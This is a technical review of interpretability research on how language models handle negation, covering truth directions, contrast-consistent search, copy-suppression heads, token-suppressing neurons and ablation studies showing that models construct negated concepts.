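One suggestion is that the model represents a second feature alongside truth, such as close association. Paris and France are closely associated with or without "not" between them. Closely associated pairs make affirmative statements true and negated statements false, so a classifier trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish association from truth.

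Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. A second direction, t_P, does so only among affirmative statements, and among negated ones it points the opposite way. The four possible cases are:

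| Statement | Polarity p | Coordinate on t_G: τ | Coordinate on t_P: τp | Sum of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Italy (false) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Italy (true) | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The two coordinates are equal in each affirmative row, so training on affirmative statements alone can't separate t_G from t_P and yields a mixture of the two. The last column shows the mixture's value for each statement if the vectors are equally long and at right angles. The mixture perfectly separates true from false affirmative statements but gives both negated statements the same value. Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes it possible to find t_G by itself.

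This account fits real activations well. In layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues measured how well each direction separates true from false statements on six topics, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. For t_G, the AUROC was 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. For t_P, it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, so t_P almost always scores false negated statements above true ones. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The two directions capture over 60 percent of the variation related to truth but only about 10 percent of all variation in the activations.

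### A product, not a sum

The coordinate on t_P is the product of truth and polarity, and no sum could replace it. If the coordinate were τ + p, it would be 2 for true affirmative statements and 0 for false ones, and 0 for true negated statements and −2 for false ones. True statements would score above false ones in both groups, so a direction learned from affirmative statements would also work on negated ones with a different threshold.

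No weighted sum of τ and p, even with a constant added, equals their product. The values of ατ + βp + γ in the first and last rows of the table add up to 2γ, and so do its values in the two middle rows. The product's values add up to +2 for the first pair of rows and −2 for the second. A model therefore can't produce this coordinate by adding a truth vector to a polarity vector. It needs a component that responds to the combination of truth and polarity, as the "hesitate" neuron does.

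The product τp is also the truth value the statement would have without "not". Inserting "not" into "Paris is in France" changes the coordinate on t_G from +1 to −1, but the coordinate on t_P stays at +1, as the association between Paris and France should. Since p times p is always 1, multiplying τp by p gives τ. A model that represents both the association and the "not" can therefore obtain the truth of the whole sentence by reversing the sign of the association whenever "not" is present.

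Bürger and colleagues interpret t_P differently. They found that true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not t_P, and concluded that the model doesn't treat these sentences as either affirmative or negated. Alternatively, the model may have no stored association between the two numbers that t_P could represent.

The formula also shows how this account can coexist with a shared negation direction. For a matched pair, inserting "not" changes the activation by

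(μ_neg − μ_orig) − 2τ t_G

where τ is the truth value of the original statement. The first part is the same for every pair on a topic and corresponds to the polarity marker. The second part is the reversal, and its sign depends on whether the original statement was true. If half of the original statements are true and half are false, averaging cancels it completely. A mean difference can therefore yield a good polarity marker and contain no trace of the reversal. If all the original statements are true, the same average mixes polarity with falsehood.

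### Newer models and other layers

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis in every layer of four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from affirmative statements about cities separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and the direction began to work only in the middle layers.

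The lengths of the two vectors explain this. By the formula, the difference between true and false is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The dot product of these two differences is

4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

which is negative if t_P is longer, zero if the two are equally long and positive if t_G is longer. In layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that t_P accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 percent. In layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and after that t_G took over. This would produce the same sequence of opposite, perpendicular and aligned directions that Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model.

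Poulis and colleagues convincingly conclude that the two-dimensional picture Bürger and colleagues drew from layer 12 captures a transition rather than a permanent property of the model. Their description of the early directions as mainly capturing polarity is less convincing. These directions were trained only on affirmative statements, so polarity alone could not have separated the true statements from the false ones, although association could have.

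The choice of layer also affects how to read *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained classifiers on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, using a single layer per model. The classifiers failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation. But they count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. For the 8B model, they also used layers 12 and 13, close to where t_G and t_P are about equally strong, so some of the failures might disappear a few layers later.

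Truth directions also seem to differ between settings, so "not" may reverse a different direction in each one. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth directions they obtained were almost at right angles to those obtained without the question. A direction learned from statements about single cities transferred poorly to statements about how many of five cities are in a given country.

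### Contrast-consistent search

The methods above, apart from clustering, need examples that someone has labelled as true or false, or as positive or negative. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, finds a truth direction without labels. It uses pairs of contrasting texts, x⁺ and x⁻, of which one must be true and the other false. A linear classifier assigns each text a probability of being true, and training minimises

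(P(x⁺) − (1 − P(x⁻)))² + min(P(x⁺), P(x⁻))²

averaged over the pairs. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the classifier from giving 0.5 to everything.

The pairs can be a statement followed by "Yes" and the same statement followed by "No" or, as in the experiments of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, a statement and its negation. In the second case, a classifier can reach zero loss without tracking truth by giving 1 to every affirmative statement and 0 to every negated one. The usual remedy is to subtract each group's average activation first. The general truth direction still satisfies both terms of the loss, because truth reverses within every pair. The other direction, t_P, doesn't, because a statement and its negation have the same coordinate on it.

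In theory, then, CCS should find the direction that works for both polarities, but in practice it is less reliable than training with labels. On topics left out of training, Bürger and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 84.8 percent for CCS and 94.6 percent for logistic regression, a standard classifier trained with labels. CCS results also varied much more from run to run.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of harmful and safe statements, some of which differ only by "not", and checked whether a classifier that accepts one statement of a pair rejects the other. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A classifier that only reacts to an extra token should do equally well with either. The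 scores worsened only in models whose representations had been consistent, which suggests that the classifier depends on the negation itself in those models. The study didn't test factual truth or measure the models' answers.

### From a reversed value to the next word

Marks and Tegmark tested whether adding a truth direction changes a model's outputs. They gave the models statements about Spanish vocabulary, each followed by "This statement is:", and added the direction to the activations at the end of the statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction computed from affirmative statements about cities scored 0.77, and including negated statements raised this to 0.85. The CCS direction scored 0.31. However, a control direction scored 0.70, which weakens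 the result. This direction came from texts with likely and unlikely endings, which had nothing to do with facts.

In this experiment, the model labels a complete statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the results don't show how probable "France" is after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark report that LLaMA-2-70B still gives France a higher probability there than any other country. Across their negated statements about cities, truth and probability correlated at −0.63, compared with +0.85 for the affirmative ones. A model can thus represent truth well enough for a classifier to detect it and still assign the false continuation a higher probability.

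The timing helps to explain this. Truth is measured at the end of the statement, after the model has read the country's name. The statement can't be true or false until it is complete, so a truth value at the full stop can influence only the text that follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this is why truth directions arise. They trained a small one-layer model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside other false ones. The model learned to separate the two because this helped it predict later tokens.

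Sentiment can affect the output sooner, because the negated word comes before the word the model has to choose. After "The film was not terrible, it was", a reversed value on "terrible" would favour positive words over negative ones. Both "terrible" and "awful" would become less likely relative to "great", even though the sentence negates only "terrible". Tigges and colleagues measure only the average gap between positive and negative words, which doesn't show whether the positive words rose, the negative words fell, or both.

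A reversal also needs a scale with two ends. "Not terrible" points towards "good", but Madrid has no opposite, and reversing a value doesn't determine whether the answer is Paris or Tokyo. Bürger et al. and Poulis et al. both leave the effects of their directions on outputs to future work. The experiments on truth and sentiment show that negation can change which kinds of words fit, but they don't identify any attention head or neuron that lowers the score of the particular word that "not" excludes.

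## The view that models exclude words by pushing them down

Language models contain parts that lower the scores (logits) of particular words, and researchers have worked out in detail how some of them operate. According to the third account, "not" works through such parts, with an attention head or neuron detecting the word to exclude and lowering its logit until another word scores higher. Most of the evidence comes from older models (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia), and some from newer models of up to 9 billion parameters.

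### Two heads that lower the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 Small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. The model scores the right name above the repeated one in 99.3 percent of such sentences, by 3.56 logits on average.

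Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect this gap. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 contribute most to Mary's lead. The researchers call them name mover heads because they attend mainly to Mary and copy the name they attend to into the output. They attend less to John because heads in earlier layers detect that the name is repeated and reduce the name movers' attention to it. This part of the circuit excludes John by not copying the name, so it doesn't have to push John's logit down.

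Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number, both counted from zero), have a large effect in the opposite direction. They also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. The researchers call them negative name mover heads. To check whether the heads do this for names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. After they reversed the sign of the result, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 98 percent of samples, compared with 12 percent for an average head.

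In this task the two heads hurt performance because they make Mary, the correct name, less likely, though not by enough to change the model's first choice. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads serve to lower the model's confidence. Training penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model may do better on average if it is slightly less confident.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more specific explanation by studying head 10.7, which they write as L10H7, on ordinary web text. They describe a mechanism with three steps:

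1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. It adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which gives "war" a better chance.

This also explains the head's behaviour in the two-name task. L10H7 lowers the logit for Mary because Mary has already occurred and the name movers are predicting it. Words that have just occurred are often poor predictions, but in this task Mary is the correct answer.

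McDougall and colleagues tested how typical the mechanism is by sampling from the 5 percent of predictions that L10H7 affected most, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, all three steps were visible: a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In one case, the text was about "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", and the head lowered the logit for a second "Adobe", which favoured "passwords".

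A head's weights are the same in every prompt, so the researchers could also test the third step on the whole vocabulary at once. They calculated the product

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

which reads from right to left, because they write vectors as columns. W_E holds the starting vector of every token. MLP0, the feed-forward block of the first layer, turns each of these into a vector closer to what L10H7 normally receives. The head's own matrix W_OV then determines what the head writes, and W_U converts that into logits.

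The result is a square table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row t and column s is the amount the head adds to the logit of t when it gives all its attention to s, leaving aside the final normalisation. The diagonal entries therefore give the head's effect on the token it attends to. A head that copies has large positive numbers there. In L10H7 the diagonal entry is among the ten lowest in its column for 84.70 percent of tokens, and in the lowest 5 percent for 98.86 percent. So when the head attends to a token, it usually lowers that token's logit more than almost any other. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". The entries have to be compared within a column because lowering every logit equally would leave the probabilities unchanged.

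In real text, the vector at a position also contains information about earlier words, so the weights alone might be misleading. McDougall and colleagues therefore collected all cases in which L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10 percent of its attention. In 78.24 percent of them, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most. The head often lowered another token even more, but in 90 percent of those cases the token it lowered most was a variant of the same word, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap", so the head acts on something closer to a word than a token.

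A similar calculation with the weights that control attention supports the second step. For 95.72 percent of tokens, predicting the token draws the head's attention to that same token more strongly than to any other. This rule is less complete on real text, where the researchers recovered just 25 percent of the head's effect when they let the attention depend only on which words the model was predicting. They recovered 61 percent after allowing for variants of a word and fitting two adjustments for each token. They say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be.

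### How much of the head this explains

The main ablation removes everything from L10H7 except copy suppression. The researchers kept what the head reads from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. For each token in that 5 percent, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the token's own logit.

They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal distribution p and the altered distribution q:

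D(p‖q) = Σ_t p(t) ln(p(t)/q(t))

This is zero if the two are identical. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − D_stripped / D_removed

where D_stripped is the average divergence with the stripped-down head and D_removed is the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced by its mean. The result was 76.9 percent, and it reached 88.1 percent for the 1 percent of predictions on which the head mattered most.

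The figure depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues looked at the size of the change in prediction error on each token, copy suppression explained only 45 percent. The same restrictions also preserve more than half of the effect of many other late heads. The researchers also found that L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, although it helps on average.

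Wang and colleagues' guess about hedging may still be partly right, but the evidence is unclear. McDougall and colleagues report that L10H7 reduces overconfidence while most other heads increase it. But they also write that removing its direct effect makes the model underconfident, when removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more confident. They leave open why such heads form. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models.

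### An exclusion that depends on the prompt

Unlike a single fixed vector, L10H7 can lower different tokens in different prompts, even though its weights are fixed, because attention selects which token it lowers. For example, a hypothetical head might subtract 5 from the logit of any token that gets its full attention and leave all other logits unchanged. For the prompt "The two largest cities in Spain are Madrid and", suppose the earlier layers give Madrid a logit of 8 and Barcelona 6. If the head puts 0.6 of its attention on Madrid, it adds 0.6 × (−5) = −3 to Madrid's logit, which falls to 5, below Barcelona's. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of repeating Madrid would fall from 88.1 to 26.9 percent.

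The second prompt is "The two largest cities in Japan are Tokyo and", where Tokyo's logit starts at 8 and Yokohama's at 6. The same head attends to Tokyo and lowers its logit to 5, so Yokohama becomes the top prediction. The head doesn't change Madrid's logit, because Madrid isn't in the prompt.

The example also shows the limits of copy suppression. The head can attend only to what is in the prompt, and "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain "Madrid". A head might still lower the logit for "Madrid" by attending to "Spain", whose vector can carry information about its capital, but the diagonal of L10H7's table isn't evidence that this happens.

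Larger models exclude words in a similar way when they write lists. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They considered whether the models avoid promoting earlier answers, much as the name movers avoid John, or promote every answer and then push the used ones down.

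The logit lens supported the second. From the middle layers on, the feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all three answers, including those the model had already given. From layer 28, attention lowered the logit of the first answer when the model was about to give the second, and lowered the logits of the first two when it was about to give the third. The feed-forward blocks also lowered the logits of answers already given, although these blocks have no direct access to earlier positions. Yan and Jia cut the attention to earlier answers and checked how the feed-forward output changed. They concluded that the feed-forward blocks amplify a signal that attention brings in.

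Asking for another city after Madrid is close in meaning to asking for a city that is not Madrid, so this is the best evidence that models of this size can exclude a word by pushing it down. It covers only lists in which all three answers were correct. For Llama, these were the lists for 122 of 168 countries and 261 of 2,077 artists. The prompt again contained the words to exclude.

### Self-repair

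Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an earlier one. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers, the model predicted Mary less strongly, so the two negative heads lowered Mary less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39 percent of the compensation by later heads. Other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, began to copy names only after the usual ones had been removed.

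In a simple example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an early part P adds x to a logit and a later part N responds by adding −0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Removing P may also remove N's response, in which case the logit falls by only 0.3x, although P's direct effect was x. The study found that both attention heads and small sets of MLP neurons respond this way, and that the final normalisation also contributes to self-repair.

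Suppressing components can also compensate for one another. If head 10.7 doesn't lower a token's logit, the token is still a strong prediction in the next layer, where head 11.10 may lower it instead. An experimenter who removes one suppressing head and sees little change therefore can't conclude that suppression was unimportant.

### Neurons that lower tokens

Some neurons also lower the logits of particular tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied neurons' output vectors by W_U and looked for those that lower the logits of a small, related set of tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. They call these suppression neurons. One lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. In five GPT-2 Medium models with different random starting weights, neurons that raise the logits of a set of tokens become more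 common from the middle of the network onwards, and suppression neurons become much more common at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern.

These neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they lower. For example, a neuron that lowers years tends to fire just before a year such as "1970". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that it works with neurons that raise years to produce a well-calibrated probability. Such neurons are therefore a poor model for "not", which should lower words that would be wrong.

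Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, describe neurons that act more like a ban on repetition. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and found neurons in the first half of the network that fire almost only on a few tokens, usually variants of one word. The largest model has 5,351 of these token detectors. In over 80 percent of them, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. For example, the neuron for "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers the score of "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that such neurons remove the current word from the residual stream to make room for the next one. The neurons do this regardless of the preceding context, so they can't distinguish a negated prompt from its original.

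Newer models use gated neurons, which can make such an effect conditional. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined these in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A gated neuron compares the residual stream x with two input vectors and adds

Swish(w_gate · x) (w_in · x) w_out

to the stream. Swish is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for strongly positive ones. If w_in and w_out point the same way, the neuron strengthens the direction it detects, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment. If they point in opposite ways, it weakens that direction, which they call depletion.

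In a conditional depletion neuron, the gate vector is roughly at right angles to the input and output vectors, so the neuron removes one direction from the residual stream only when it detects another. Negation could work this way. Suppose w_gate matched the negation direction, w_in matched a direction m that raises Madrid's score, and w_out was −m. With "not" in the prompt, the neuron would reduce m in proportion to how much of it the stream contained. Without "not", the gate would be near zero and Madrid would keep its score. The neuron would multiply the negation signal by the current prediction, and unlike L10H7, it wouldn't need the word "Madrid" in the prompt.

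This neuron is hypothetical, and none of the six that Gerstner and Schütze describe in detail has a gate for negation. Depletion neurons are fairly rare. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they detect, and over 80 percent of those are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical neuron tends towards enrichment in the early-middle layers and towards depletion in the last few. Gerstner and Schütze contrast this with earlier findings in GPT-2 and OPT, where comparable token-lowering neurons were mostly in early layers.

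Even a depletion neuron doesn't always lower its token. One in the last layer of OLMo-7B often lowers "again" where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". But after "once", where "again" is plausible, its activation can turn slightly negative, which raises "again". Gerstner and Schütze worked mainly from the weights and did no ablations, so it isn't known how much these neurons affect the output.

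### Copying comes first in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) returned to the two-name task in *Copying Before Suppression* to find out when suppression develops. They used saved versions of three Pythia models from different stages of training. Early on, all three models go through a period of preferring the repeated name. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model with 160 million parameters (160M) scores the right name higher in only 31.7 percent of prompts, even though its predictions on ordinary text are steadily improving.

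The researchers identified a set of heads that raise the repeated name at this stage. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the correct name's position by 0.29 to 0.80 logits, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the name the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution moved towards the new name, which shows that they were copying.

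Dahiya and Blondin then found the head that most favours the right name at the end of training and traced it back through training. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 Small, this head pushes down the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The table compares the head at the model's worst point and at the end of training.

| Pythia model | Attention to the repeated name, worst point → end | Direct effect on its logit, worst point → end | Share of the improvement recovered by transplant |
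|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.034 → −6.22 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.005 → −2.10 | 67.9% |
| 1B | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.025 → −7.27 | 40.5% |

The last column comes from an experiment that put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and changed nothing else. In the 160M model, this moved the gap between the right and wrong names from −0.753 to +0.849, so one head's learned ability to suppress was enough to reverse the model's average preference.

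Other parts of the models contribute too. In the fully trained models, replacing the head's output with its average shrank the gap by 1.59 to 2.66 logits, but the models still chose the right name in 78 to 99 percent of prompts. Two GPT-2 models showed a similar order of development, though Dahiya and Blondin don't claim that the mechanism is the same. They don't know why copying comes first, but suggest that suppression may become useful only once something is promoting the wrong name.

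### Suppression without "not"

None of these studies compares a negated prompt with its original, so they show that models can suppress words but not that "not" causes the suppression. A head that lowers Madrid's logit by 3 in both prompts doesn't contribute to the difference in that logit between them. A part of the model can explain negation only if it lowers the original answer's logit more when "not" is present.

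A defender of this account can reply that the parts of a model that suppress words work across different tasks. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that suppress names in the two-name task also tend to suppress the expected next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. L10H7 ranks highest in GPT-2 Small on both measures. If one head can serve such different tasks, a model could plausibly use it, or something similar, for negation. Zhou and colleagues also provide a little direct evidence, reporting weak suppression by attention in the middle layers when a prompt contains "not".

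The reply makes suppression a reasonable hypothesis, but it doesn't connect "not" to the component that suppresses. The attention head L10H7 responds when the model is predicting a word that already appears in the text, whether or not that word is negated. Yoon and colleagues find that when the text contains "not", some heads attend less to the source of the original answer, such as "Spain", and they interpret this as weakened retrieval.

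If retrieval does weaken, a suppressing part might even reduce the effect of "not" on the original answer. In the example with P and N, suppose that "not" halves P's contribution from x to 0.5x, and that N cancels 70 percent of P's contribution in both prompts. The net contribution falls from 0.3x to 0.15x, a drop of 0.15x. Without N, it would have fallen by 0.5x.

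## The view that models construct the negated concept

To complete "A substance that is not a gas is", a model could lower the scores of gases such as oxygen and helium, or it could work out that "not a gas" means a solid or a liquid and raise the scores of words that fit. According to the fourth account, models mainly do the second. Both strategies can give "iron" the same lead over "oxygen", but they affect other words differently. Lowering the scores of gases improves "Tuesday" relative to "oxygen" as much as it improves "iron", while a representation of "solid" raises the score of "iron" but not "Tuesday".

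Zhou and colleagues turned this contrast into two hypotheses about phrases of the form "X that is not Y". Under the suppression hypothesis, attention heads attend to Y and lower the scores of related words, much as copy suppression lowers the score of a word that has already occurred. Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a vector for the whole phrase "not Y" that raises the scores of words that fit the phrase. They conclude that models do both and that construction contributes more. Their study is the main evidence for the construction hypothesis, and its experiments on the mechanism cover two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

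### Wrong answers from models that react to "not"

The researchers wrote 81 pairs of factual questions by hand and used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, on subjects ranging from insects and planets to careers and operating systems. They put each one into four wordings, which makes 648 entries:

- "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"
- "An animal that is not an amphibian is"
- "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is"
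- "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is"

The original prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is", so both have the same number of words. But "indeed" is emphatic and may itself strengthen the original answer. The negated prompts all contain an explicit marker such as "not". Zhou and colleagues didn't test words with a built-in negation such as "unhappy", adverbs such as "seldom", or pronouns such as "nobody".

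Each entry comes with two candidate answers, for example "frog" for the original prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The lead of the new answer over the original answer in a prompt P is

Δ(P) = ℓ(new | P) − ℓ(original | P)

where ℓ is the logit. Two measures follow from it:

accuracy on negated prompts = share of entries with Δ(P_neg) > 0

sensitivity = share of entries with Δ(P_neg) − Δ(P_orig) > 0

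Suppose "frog" has a logit of 9 and "dog" 4 in the original prompt, and "not" changes these to 7 and 6. The lead of "dog" over "frog" rises from −5 to −1. The entry counts as a failure for accuracy, because "frog" still scores higher, but as a success for sensitivity, because the lead rose. It would also count as a success for sensitivity if the lead had risen only to −4.9.

Zhou and colleagues applied both measures to six models of roughly 7 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. They used the base versions, which have not been further trained to act as assistants. Accuracy on the negated prompts was between 45 and 58 percent, about what guessing would give, yet sensitivity was above 95 percent in every model. So "not" reliably shifts these models towards the right answer, but about half the time the shift is too small.

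To check that the shift wasn't an accident of scoring, the researchers replaced the two candidate answers with random tokens and recomputed the average shift, 500 times per model. The random tokens did not produce a shift as large as the real one (p < 0.002 for all six models).

They also repeated the test with several answers of each kind, supplied by GPT-4o, and compared the average logits. Sensitivity was again at least 97.1 percent, and accuracy on the original prompts was at least 88.7 percent. Accuracy on the negated prompts ranged from 52.8 percent in Mistral to 64.2 percent in Qwen2.5. The gap between sensitivity and accuracy on negated prompts therefore remained, although the choice of answers evidently changes the scores by several points.

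### Cutting off the shortcut

Zhou and colleagues explain the puzzle as a conflict inside the model. Some components process "not" correctly, but attention heads in later layers, which they call shortcut heads, still promote the original answer.

To test this, they needed to switch off attention without putting the model into a state it never otherwise reaches. Trained models already do something close to this. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. Much of it goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes sinks as storing surplus attention that may carry no information. It also reports that sinks did not emerge in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used a form of attention whose weights did not have to add up to 1.

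The ablation uses the sink as an off switch:

1. The model processes the negated prompt normally up to a chosen layer.
2. From that layer on, the heads at the last token may attend only to the first token and to the last token itself. They can't fetch anything more from "not" or "amphibian".
3. The feed-forward blocks in those layers keep working on what has already arrived.
4. The researchers compare the final logits of the two answers, then repeat the procedure for other starting layers and report the best result.

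Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. The other models also scored above the 45 to 58 percent range of the unmodified models, as the table shows. Its last column gives the best accuracy from applying the logit lens to an intermediate layer, which in effect removes the later feed-forward blocks as well as the later attention.

| Model | Best layer to start the cut (of total) | Accuracy with later attention cut | Best accuracy with the logit lens |
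|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17 (of 32) | 67.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 23 (of 28) | 65.4% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 28 (of 36) | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 (of 42) | 66.1% | 59.7% |
| Mistral | 18 (of 32) | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 21 (of 32) | 68.7% | 61.6% |

Zhou and colleagues find that accuracy on the original prompts is already close to its normal level at the layer where the cut works best. With later attention removed, the models still mostly choose "frog" when the prompt asks for an amphibian, and they choose "dog" more often when it asks for something else. These results count against the idea that the cut simply weakens "frog" in every prompt. In a model that ignored "not", that would raise accuracy on the negated prompts but lower it by the same amount on the original ones.

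The gap between the last two columns is informative too. If everything needed for the right answer were already legible at the starting layer, the logit lens should do as well as the cut. In Llama it does 14 points worse, which suggests that the later feed-forward blocks turn earlier material into an answer. (The logit lens can also simply be a poor reader of middle layers.)

The shortcut explains only part of the failure, since about a third of the negated prompts still come out wrong even with the best ablation. Choosing the best layer on the same prompts also inflates the result somewhat, because scores on 648 entries built from 162 questions can differ by a few points by chance. Llama's gain of 17 points is much larger than that, but the evidence is weaker for the two Qwen models. Without any ablation, they reached about 64 percent when the researchers averaged over several answers, nearly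 as much as with ablation and a single pair of answers. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but changing the answers seems to matter about as much in these models as removing the shortcut.

Some evidence suggests that the bias develops early in training. Accuracy near 50 percent could mean that a model is guessing, or that a systematic preference for the original answer is competing with a working response to "not". Zhou and colleagues tracked OLMo 2's accuracy over time using its public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. On negated prompts, accuracy fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off, whereas a model that was only guessing would have stayed near 50 percent. During the fall, "not" already shifted the model away from the original answer, even though the model was giving that answer more often overall.

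This resembles the early preference for the repeated name that Dahiya and Blondin saw in the Pythia models. However, the checkpoints show when the bias appeared, not when the components behind it formed. Zhou and colleagues say only that the shortcut attention could have formed at that stage.

### From "not" to "solid"

If the later layers of the fully trained model interfere with negation, the processing that helps the model handle "not" must happen in earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues trace this processing in stages, starting with the word that "not" negates.

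For each pair of prompts, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of Y, such as "gas". They used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to the two dimensions along which they varied most, then found the line that best separated negated from original prompts and tested it on held-out prompts. By layer 4, the separation was almost perfect, so attention in the first few layers must have carried information about "not" to "gas".

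Because the original prompts contain "indeed", a classifier could succeed by recognising either word. Taken alone, the finding shows only that information about the preceding wording is present at "gas", and early attention heads carry forward such information for many kinds of words. It does not yet show that the model has combined that wording with "gas" into a new concept.

Information then passes from "gas" to the last token, where the model forms its answer. Zhou and colleagues used two methods to find the layers responsible. In the first, a version of path patching, they replaced the attention output of a few neighbouring layers at the last token in the negated run with the output from the original run. They held the attention weights in all other layers fixed, let the feed-forward blocks respond, and counted how often the model's preference flipped from the new answer back to the original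 one.

The second method used the attention sink again, this time in a narrow window of layers instead of in every layer after a given point. Patching can bring back "frog" either by deleting what the model had computed from "not" or by importing support for "frog" from the original run, and the result doesn't show which. The sink imports nothing, so if the answer flips, the model must have lost something it needed. For both methods, the researchers averaged scores over several answers to avoid picking out layers that matter only for a single token.

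In Llama, both methods identified attention around layer 14 as important, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers cut it. Cutting attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, and cutting much later layers had little effect. The large-scale cut worked best from layer 17 because it removed the heads that take the shortcut but kept the heads that carry "not gas", which are only about three layers earlier. Attention in the middle layers was also important in Mistral.

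The logit lens gave an idea of what the attention around layer 14 transfers. The attention output at the last token raised "solid" when Y was "gas", "America" when Y was "in Asia", and "inland" when Y was "located near the ocean". Finally, feed-forward blocks in later layers raise specific answers that fit, such as metals.

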